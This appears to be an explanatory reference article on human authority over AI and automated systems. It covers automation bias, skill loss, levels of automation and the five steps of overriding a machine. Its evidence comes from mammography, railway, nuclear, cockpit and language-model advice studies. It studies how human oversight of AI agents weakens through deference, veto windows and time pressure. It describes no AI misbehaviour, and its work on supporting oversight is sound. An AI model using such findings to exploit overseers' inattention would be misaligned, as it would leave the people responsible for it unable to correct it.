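# Human authority in human-AI teams: deference, skill loss and the power to override

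## What does it mean for a person to be in charge of a machine teammate?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system that depend on each other's work and pursue a shared goal. Hospitals, airlines and armed forces use such teams, and they usually put a person formally in charge. That person has the right to reject the machine's proposals or stop its actions. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have studied for decades when people use that right and when they follow a machine that is wrong.

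In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist examines a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, while software marks the regions it scores as suspicious. The radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests, regardless of what the software marked. This practice is now common. *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a survey of 215 breast radiologists in which 47% had adopted AI for detecting cancer.

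In July 2026 Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues published an experiment on how mammography readers perform when AI software misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed the images unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In 14 of the 60 cases, the tool had failed to mark a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. The test was small and included 28 software errors in 60 cases, so its averages don't carry over to a clinic. But the readers had lost none of their authority and were free to recall all 14 women whose cancers the tool missed.

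### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, and the readers kept all of it. Effective authority is actual influence over the decision, whoever holds the right to make it. On the missed cancers, much of that influence had moved to the software. Ability means having the skill, information and time to do the job, and the unaided results show that the readers had the skill to find most of these tumours. Responsibility means having to answer for the outcome. It stays with the person who signs the report because, as Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, an AI system cannot carry full responsibility for a decision.

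Economists have a model of how formal and effective authority separate. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, imagine a boss and a subordinate who looks for projects. ("Real authority" is their term for effective authority.) The boss can always overrule him. Finding out what the projects are worth takes effort, though, and she succeeds only with probability E, while he succeeds with probability e. If she knows the projects, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only he knows them, her best move is to accept his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out far worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

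E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The subordinate therefore settles a share (1 − E)·e of all cases without having the right to settle any. Now put an AI system in his place. If it always has an informed proposal (e = 1) and its supervisor looks properly into one case in ten, the system effectively makes 90% of the decisions.

Aghion and Tirole's argument applies to screening software even though the software, unlike their subordinate, has no wishes of its own. The argument only requires proposals that sometimes differ from what an informed boss would choose, and faulty software produces those. In the model, a boss who rubber-stamps a proposal is making the right choice given what she knows at that moment. She lost control earlier, when she had too much other work to look into the proposal.

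### Teammate or tool?

"Human-AI team" is used here in nearly the same sense as in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of US experts wrote with military operations in mind. The committee distinguishes teammates from tools by their interdependence and some degree of autonomy. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but none of these has its own role to coordinate with the soldier's, or a shared understanding of the task. People who each report to an officer and wait for orders aren't a team either. By this standard, the mammogram software is closer to a tool than a teammate.

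An AI system can be a teammate without resembling a human. The National Academies committee prefers to compare AI systems with working animals, such as a search dog that contributes to a rescue without searching the way a person would. Being a member of a team also doesn't determine who commands it. In the committee's example of an aircraft crew, one member flies and another navigates, and the pilot may also have the final say. The committee wants a person to have the final say in human-AI teams, partly because people bear the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they stay engaged.

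The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" overstates what designers can deliver and may mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear whose goals the machine serves. The committee replied that the team idea draws on decades of research on coordination and mutual back-up, though it conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates. The dispute continues, and in 2025 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*

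A finding about one human-AI team may well not hold for another, because the term covers quite different kinds of team. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers and found five kinds. In one study, a person and an AI system checked faces at the entrance to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system carried out aerial reconnaissance photography.

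*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the idea of the machine as a colleague to J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay on "man-computer symbiosis", and the idea of the machine as a tool to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for augmenting human intellect. Most of the early evidence came from cockpits and control rooms, where engineers in the 1970s used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which an operator sets the goals, watches the automatic system and steps in when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", one of which is that advanced automation makes the human contribution more crucial while leaving people less likely to have the manual skills for it. Researchers in medicine and the military later studied the same questions for systems that give advice. The systems being studied changed again with large language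 models. Lou and colleagues describe AI agents that plan a task in several steps, carry it out and revise their own work. Unlike an autopilot, which holds the heading a pilot has chosen, an agent may also choose the intermediate goals, so the person in charge has more to check and may not see it until later.

### The five steps of an override

Overriding a machine means rejecting, changing or stopping what it proposes or does, in time to matter. The person has to notice a problem, judge that the machine is wrong, decide to act, have the means to act, and act before the harm is done. The National Academies committee reports that a NATO working group reached a similar list of what the person needs: freedom of choice, a way to affect the system, time, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. All five steps of an override must succeed, so if each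 did so nine times in ten, independently of the others, the override would succeed only 59% of the time.

At least some of the Nottingham readers failed to notice cancers that the tool had missed. Eye-tracking cameras recorded 0.44 fixations per second on these cancers, against 0.47 when the readers worked alone. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the study's lead author, Adnan Taib, and colleagues, who attribute the undetected tumours to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That is probably only part of the explanation, since the change in eye movements is tiny compared with the 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it.

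That would be a failure to judge the machine's advice, which requires something to compare the advice with. A radiologist can at least go back to the image, but a bank clerk who sees only a risk score has nothing to check it against, and her formal authority doesn't help her tell whether the score is wrong. The National Academies committee recommends showing people the basis for a machine's advice in a form they can easily understand, but warns that the advice may still bias them.

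Someone who is fairly sure that the machine is wrong may still defer to it, because disagreeing is risky. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, although the radiologist missed the bleed in both cases. An earlier study with more than 1,300 participants, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), suggested that people blame radiologists more for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the 2026 study, said, "If you disagree with AI and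 you're wrong, this will be used against you." These are reactions to invented cases, and no court has to follow them, but a doctor who expects them has a reason to accept the flag and order the extra tests.

A person in charge may have no means to intervene, or only one that is too crude. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and its supervisor has only a switch that halts all payments. She may let a doubtful payment through because using the switch would stop the business. Intervention also becomes harder when several superiors must all agree to it, as Aghion and Tirole observe.

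The last constraint is time. The National Academies committee uses the term "on-the-loop control" for machines that work so fast, or in such volume, that nobody expects a human to catch an error before it happens. This kind of control may be necessary in fields such as cyber defence. The overseer can still switch the system off or change its behaviour to guard against further errors, but this does not undo an error that has already happened.

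### Bias, complacency and losing the loop

In human factors research, automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor shows this bias if they read the software's diagnosis first and then order no test that could contradict it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that the bias erodes a user's ability to exercise meaningful control over the system.

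The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as the Nottingham readers did with the unmarked cancers. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Radiologists in a Milan study did so in around a third of cases when given deliberately false recommendations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. People can resist one error and still commit the other. When the tool marked something harmless, the Nottingham readers cleared more of those images with its help (39%) than without it (21%).

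Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an editorial on the Nottingham experiment that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, links complacency to handling several tasks at once, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

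Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a pilot sees the fuel gauge dropping, recognises a leak and works out that the aircraft will not reach its destination. A person is out of the loop when they lack the awareness or practice to step in because the machine has been doing the work, like a driver who must suddenly take the wheel at roadworks after the car has steered itself for an hour. The more reliable the automation and the larger its share of the task, the less likely its overseers are to be ready when it fails. The National Academies committee calls this pattern the "automation conundrum".

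### When following the machine makes sense

Following a machine is still often a good choice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reserved the word "misuse" for overreliance on automation and treated using automation as a normal choice. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard method, in which two people read each image, and it cleared healthy women just as reliably (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This is compatible with the Nottingham result, because the drop to 39% concerns only cancers that the software missed. A tool that misses few cancers can help readers more with the ones it detects than it harms their reading of the ones it misses.

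Deference here means adopting the machine's proposal or action without independently judging that it is right. Reliance is justified when a person has good evidence of how the machine performs on this kind of case and some idea of where it fails. A person can defer to a machine and still be justified in relying on it. Suppose the software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a clinician working alone is right in 85. If she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she will do better by always following it than by always using her own judgment, and she can defend that policy even though she hasn't judged each case herself. She can no longer defend it once the software changes, is used on patients unlike those it was tested on, or contradicts something she can plainly see.

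It is hard to tell from the outside whether a person is making the decision or deferring to the machine. A radiologist who has studied the image and agrees with the software signs the same report as one who barely glanced at it, and both reports are correct as long as the software is right. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence about who is deciding. To find out, researchers have to look at cases where the machine is wrong, and because good machines make few errors, researchers often plant some.

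## How is work divided between people and machines, and what does a larger machine share cost?

A person's chances of overriding a machine depend partly on which parts of the job the machine does. Researchers call the assignment of tasks and decisions to people or machines role allocation, or function allocation in older texts. Designers may fix the allocation in advance or let it change during the work. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about how to do it well, and they still disagree about the drawbacks of giving the machine more of the work.

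### From Fitts's list to four stages

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgment. Machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. The list later became known as "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at, machines are better at". Designers took from it the rule of giving each task to the side that does it better.

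Some entries are outdated. Fitts's group assigned pattern perception to people, but software now marks suspicious regions on mammograms. To apply the rule, a designer also needs data on how well people and machines would each do the task in the new system. Fitts's group called for research to supply it. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that this data is still largely missing, and they quote Price's 1985 verdict: "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will."

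Fitts's list assigns whole tasks. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described how a person and a computer could share a single decision. Their scale has ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

1. The person decides and acts without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
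3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if she asks.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it determines that it should.
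10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person.

Effective authority can shift substantially from the person to the computer between levels 5 and 7. At level 5 nothing happens until the person agrees, so a distracted supervisor holds up the work. At level 6 the computer acts unless she vetoes in time, so a distracted supervisor has in effect said yes. From level 7 upwards she can only undo what the computer has done or stop it from doing more. Her authority also depends on the pace of decisions. Suppose the agent that pays a company's invoices proposes 200 payments an hour and allows 30 seconds to veto each one. Spending the full 30 seconds on every payment would take 100 minutes, so although she may stop any payment, she has time to examine only 120 of the 200 this carefully. Experiments can test how much worse a veto works than an approval in practice.

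In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The mammogram software, for instance, does much of the analysis but leaves the choice and the action to the radiologist. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson describe the levels for the first stage. At a low level the machine helps to collect information, at a medium level it organises it, perhaps by priority, and at a high level it filters it, so that the operator no longer gets the full raw data. Even if the machine decides nothing, the operator can hardly object to a conclusion on the basis of data she never saw.

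The term "degree of automation" combines both ideas. A system has a higher degree if it automates a stage more fully or reaches into later stages. This definition doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another, and it can't rank every pair. For example, it doesn't establish whether a machine that does all the analysis but makes no recommendations is more or less automated than one that helps a little at all four stages.

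### One train, three degrees of automation

Railway signalling illustrates how different degrees of automation affect someone who has to override the machine. A signaller decides which train may move where, and a safety system called the interlocking prevents her from sending two trains onto the same section of track. British signallers otherwise divide the work with machines in three ways, which Balfe and colleagues compared in a simulator. Suppose a platform at a busy station has just closed, and the next train normally stops there.

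| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the signaller must know to override it | What she must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the position and identity of each train and blocks unsafe routes | The train's route, its timing and possible conflicts, which she works out anyway | Choose another route; the train waits until she does |
| Auto-Routes | Also sends any train that reaches the start of a chosen path along that path | Which path is active, and which trains need a different one | Cancel the path before the train reaches it, then set another |
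| Automatic Route Setting (ARS) | Also reads the timetable, settles conflicts between trains and sets the routes | What ARS is about to do, and why that would be wrong | Block the track before ARS uses it, then route the train by hand |

The signaller has the same formal authority in every row. In the manual arrangement, she almost certainly knows what she needs to know, because working it out is her job. With ARS, she has to reconstruct that knowledge and also predict what the machine will do. Interviews and observations before the experiment had suggested that more automation reduced signallers' physical work, but that their mental work may have risen because they had to think ahead of ARS to control it, which the system's complexity made harder.

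Signallers place electronic markers called "reminders" on pieces of track to keep trains off them for safety. They found that ARS does not send trains onto marked track, so they also use reminders to steer it when there is no safety problem. In the experiment, they spent an average of about 14 seconds per quarter of an hour placing reminders with ARS, compared with two or three seconds with the other two arrangements, although the closed platform needed protecting in all three.

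### What lists and levels leave out

Steering ARS with reminders is a task that didn't exist before ARS. Sidney Dekker and David Woods made this kind of objection to Fitts's approach in their 2002 article "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?". When a machine takes over part of a person's work, it changes the rest and adds new tasks, such as setting the machine up, watching it and guessing what it will do next. A list with one column for people and another for machines leaves out these new tasks.

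Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that found several airlines had started with rigid levels of cockpit automation and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop of petroleum engineers, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. The car industry's 0-to-5 scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, though both affect how the car moves.

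The slide presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes how Jamieson and Skraaning tried to grade six realistic nuclear plant scenarios by level of automation. They counted how often and how long the automatic devices were active, and how much the operators did by hand. They could get almost any grading by changing the formula, and none of the formulas matched the grades that process experts had given.

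According to the National Academies committee, David Kaber and Mica Endsley have defended the scales, arguing that levels give a precise meaning to vague words like "semi-autonomous", that they help researchers study effects on people systematically, that they can change during the work, and that designers can't avoid the choices the levels describe. The railway example supports them to some extent. Balfe and colleagues used the four stages to specify exactly what each arrangement added, which makes the added burden on the signaller easier to see. The scales seem to work better for describing one task than for predicting how people will perform across a whole plant or cockpit.

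An alternative is to start from how people and machines depend on each other. In coactive design, a method that the roboticist Matt Johnson and colleagues developed, designers go through a job step by step and assess whether each party can do the step alone, can do it but not reliably, can only help, or can't do it. They then look for ways each side could support the other and work out what the interface must provide to make that possible. Each side must be able to observe the other's relevant state and intentions, predict its actions well enough to plan around them, and direct it.

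ARS does poorly by this standard. Signallers can see the trains and the routes, but they have difficulty predicting the system, and they direct it with a tool made for another purpose. ARS also depends on signallers, because it can't take account of every circumstance and they must, in effect, inform it that a platform has closed. A coactive designer would probably let signallers see the next few routes ARS will set and change one without blocking the track. The National Academies committee counted this line of work among several promising efforts in a field with few methods for analysing such interactions in detail.

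"Playbook" control is another way to make a machine easier to direct. The supervisor picks from a set of prepared behaviours, called plays, and can restrict how the machine carries one out, leaving the remaining choices to the machine. The committee reports that this reduces workload, even in situations the plays weren't designed for. It also warns that people who queue up many tasks this way may know less about what is going on and notice too late that they need to intervene.

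The division of work can also change during a task. In adaptable automation the person changes it, and in adaptive automation the system does. For example, US fighter aircraft carry an adaptive system that overrides the pilot and takes over the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The help would come too late if the pilot had to hand over control deliberately. Adaptable automation keeps the person in charge of the division, but a busy operator may have no time to change it. Designers can also shift tasks back to people at intervals to keep them engaged.

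Teams of AI agents have brought back the problem of the two-column list in another form. By 2026 developers commonly gave agents job titles such as "planner", "researcher" or "critic", and a person may get one of these titles too. A title describes the kind of contribution expected but doesn't specify decision rights. If the invoice system has a human "critic", her title doesn't establish whether she can block a payment or only comment on it, whether the paying agent must wait for her, who settles a disagreement between her and the planner, or whether her silence counts as approval. Critics at two companies could be at levels 5 and 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Despite its faults, the scale is useful here because a designer has to answer these questions to place a role on it.

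### The higher they are, the harder they fall

In an early study, published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and varied how much control the person kept. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. The loss of situation awareness was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where the person still took part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought that people process information more passively when they only monitor it than when they have to use it.

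Researchers later named the broader pattern the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues illustrate it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a system that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. While the system works, surgeons should be faster and more accurate with a more automated version. If it fails or makes an error, surgeons using that version should do worse than those using a less automated one.

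The main evidence is a meta-analysis from 2014, in which Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kiris's. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each study they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Without ties it is

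τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means that results improved at every step up in automation, and −1 that they worsened at every step. With a correction for ties, a study of three systems in which only the most automated one stood out as better scores 0.82.

The correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and routine performance averaged 0.51 over 16 studies, so more automation usually helped when it worked. Performance after a failure tended to be worse with more automation (−0.34 over nine studies). Situation awareness (−0.29) and workload (−0.24) also tended to fall as automation rose, though the workload results differed sharply between studies, and two studies found much higher workload with more automation.

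The trade-off looked steepest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that covered this shift, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues argued that people stay informed about a situation when they make the choices themselves, and advised keeping people involved in decisions wherever a failure would be serious. The advice is plausible, and the National Academies committee gives similar advice for AI, saying that risk is lowest for systems that help people understand a situation and highest for systems that complete a whole function. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure, and members of the meta-analysis team carried out both.

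Rankings also can't show whether the trade is worth making. Suppose a higher degree of automation gains b on each routine case and loses c on each failure, and failures make up a share p of all cases. It pays off if

(1 − p)·b > p·c, that is, if p < b / (b + c).

If the harm from a failure (c) is 50 times the gain from a routine case (b), the extra automation is worthwhile as long as the share of cases that are failures (p) is below about one in 51. A tau of −0.34 gives the direction of the loss but doesn't measure c. A hospital choosing between two systems would have to measure b, c and p itself.

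### A stuck valve in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the evidence came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and one of these had military personnel do tasks outside their own field. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. Endsley has since pointed out that the 20 controllers tended to perform worse with the aid than without it when the aid was unreliable (p = 0.14). If there were no real effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence for either side.

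The two critics then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a simulator that reproduced the whole control room of a nuclear power plant. They tested the system that relieves excess pressure, with four degrees of computer help ranging from none to a largely automatic procedure. During the test, one valve failed and left another stuck open, so the automatic procedure couldn't continue and the crew had to close a different valve to contain the problem. The stuck valve caused trouble again later, when the reactor shut down automatically.

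Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, with no significant difference in response time, task performance or workload. The lumberjack account predicts lower awareness and worse performance for crews with more automation. Operators did, however, report more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the system as automation increased. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the effect sizes were 0.30 for situation awareness, 0.20 for the out-of-the-loop ratings and 0.41 for the cooperation ratings. An earlier experiment in a French simulator found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures.

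Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear study was not a proper test, mainly because the failure was in a valve rather than in the operators' aid. They wanted a test in which the aid suddenly disappeared, suggested a wrong step or left out a critical fact. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a fault if it keeps working. They also noted that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures, and that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Finally, they thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings.

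To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators after each scenario to rate how important various plant measurements had been, then compared the ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues also objected to this method, arguing that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion. They added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments, which gave them a 94% chance (statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely answers the complaint that they had too little data, unless the real effect is small. On situation awareness, they argued that there is no well-validated measure for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself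 accepted indirect measures, such as operators' errors.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses aviation accidents to argue that automation "failure" should mean more than a breakdown. Automation can work exactly as its designers intended and still do the wrong thing because a sensor gives it false data. To the pilots, this is a failure of the automation, whichever part is at fault.

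Endsley, who joined the dispute in 2024, agreed with them on this point and accepted the stuck valve as a realistic failure, but she still rejected their conclusion. Each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the failure could hardly have surprised them after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews varied widely in whether and when they found the solution, even in later scenarios. Endsley also pointed to 26 accidents and incidents with automated aircraft, 58% of which she attributed to pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. Those cases prove that this happens to experts, but not that more automation makes it more frequent, because the list leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

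The nuclear study refutes the strong version of the lumberjack claim, that a higher degree of automation reliably makes people worse at handling whatever goes wrong. Expert crews coped with a broken valve about equally well at every degree. The study doesn't show how they would have coped if the automatic procedure had been wrong about which valve to open. The 2014 meta-analysis doesn't quite show how people respond to wrong advice either, because its measure of failure was a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand. A breakdown is hard to miss, but someone who has to override a machine usually faces one that is still running and looks normal. The meta-analysis did include cases where people followed wrong advice without noticing, but it counted them as signs of poor situation awareness and pooled them with other measures, so its averages don't show how much more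 often people make such errors at a higher degree of automation. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the lumberjack effect's relevance to complex real work an open question.

### Signallers and drivers

The railway experiment is one of the few others to use experts and realistic equipment. Balfe and colleagues recruited six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. Each signaller worked with each of the three arrangements for half an hour, and the researchers closed a platform halfway through every session.

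The simulator scored the signallers' results against the timetable. They averaged 75% with manual routing, 82% with Auto-Routes and 85% with ARS. Scores also varied least with ARS, though two of the six signallers did better with Auto-Routes. The difference between Auto-Routes and ARS was not significant, and Balfe and colleagues suggest that Auto-Routes, which is simpler and cheaper, may provide much of the benefit.

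When the platform closed, the signallers' workload ratings rose more with ARS than with the other two arrangements, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale, as they went from watching the system to working around it. They still rated ARS as the least demanding arrangement because it kept routing trains elsewhere on the network. Before the closure, they had often leaned back and watched passively. Over the whole session, they did so for about six minutes in every fifteen with ARS, compared with about 20 seconds with manual routing.

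This fits the lumberjack account's prediction for routine work, and the jump in workload shows how demanding it is to come back into the loop. The experiment can't test the rest of the account because the simulator gave only one score for the whole half-hour. The signallers' performance with ARS may have held up after the platform closed, or a very good first half may have made up for a poor second one.

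There is far more evidence from cars. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. The cars controlled their own steering and speed, while the drivers had to supervise and be ready to take over at any time. Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in mental workload between supervising the car and driving it, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as using a phone, when the system was on.

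Familiarity may make this worse. In two of the road studies, with 32 and 23 drivers, those who already had experience with such systems spent more time on other tasks while the automation was driving. Vasta and Biondi's results concern the first step of an override, which is noticing the problem, since a driver looking at a phone is less likely to notice the car drifting out of its lane. The results don't show how well a distracted driver recovers when the system makes a mistake, because Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at take-overs.

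## How often do people in charge follow a machine that is wrong?

In several of the best-known experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice more than half the time, even with contradicting evidence in front of them. These rates may not hold for doctors or pilots at work, because the rate varies a lot with the task and researchers plant far more errors than a good machine makes. Recent research on AI agents also covers decisions that have no right answer, where people can defer to the machine even though it can't be wrong.

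### Missed events and false alerts in the cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. In each session, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required the student to press a button. Half the students had an aid that usually announced these events and displayed the right response, but for six events it displayed nothing, and for another six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

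*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the average number of correct responses. The "about 6" in the table is the total minus the other rows.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. They didn't think the aid was infallible, since on average they guessed that it announced 81% of events. It actually announced 94%.

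Over the whole session, students with the aid scored higher than students without it. The article's abstract says that students without the aid did better, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid averaged about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it worked (b) and about 0.52 fewer when it failed (c). If every event matters equally, the aid breaks even when it fails on a fraction b / (b + c) of events, or about one in five. In a real cockpit, events don't matter equally, since missing one fire is worse than missing many radio calls.

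Error rates were somewhat lower in a second experiment, with 144 students. Skitka reports that the students followed 54% of the wrong instructions (commission errors) and missed 31% of the unannounced events (omission errors). Commission errors were again more common, although the students could have spotted a wrong instruction by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Professional pilots did no better when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in a flight simulator. A computerised display showed a warning of an engine fire that didn't exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. According to Aviation Today (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine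 running.

The pilots had rejected the policy of treating a doubtful alert as real, although a pilot could defend it because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down and an engine fire can be disastrous. Aviation Today mentions an experiment by other researchers in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

### Wrong labels on mammograms

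In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Comparing radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong labels probably exaggerates the harm done by the wrong ones. Correct labels may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have managed alone, in which case part of the gap comes from that benefit. The Nottingham experiment avoided this problem by comparing readers' aided results with their own unaided ones, so despite its small size it gives a better estimate of how much harm a real tool's misses can do.

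*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, treats findings from single studies or simulated reading sessions as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting that harm is. The evidence that AI support helps doctors detect cancer is stronger because it includes large randomised trials.

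### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone in charge can also put off a decision, as a radiologist does when she orders another scan. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this choice. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a wrong answer. Some participants had access to its answers and the others worked alone.

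In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, they were 35% and 1%.

Many of the extra answers were wrong, and the advice also led people to give fewer right answers. When nothing was at stake, people working alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with access to the model. In the only experiment that measured it, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

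Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that repeated this rule with every question, people with access to the model still declined only 8% of the questions. They got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People working alone under the same rule lost about 3 cents.

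In that experiment, the money cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of correct answers among people with access to AI from 11% to 16%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments.

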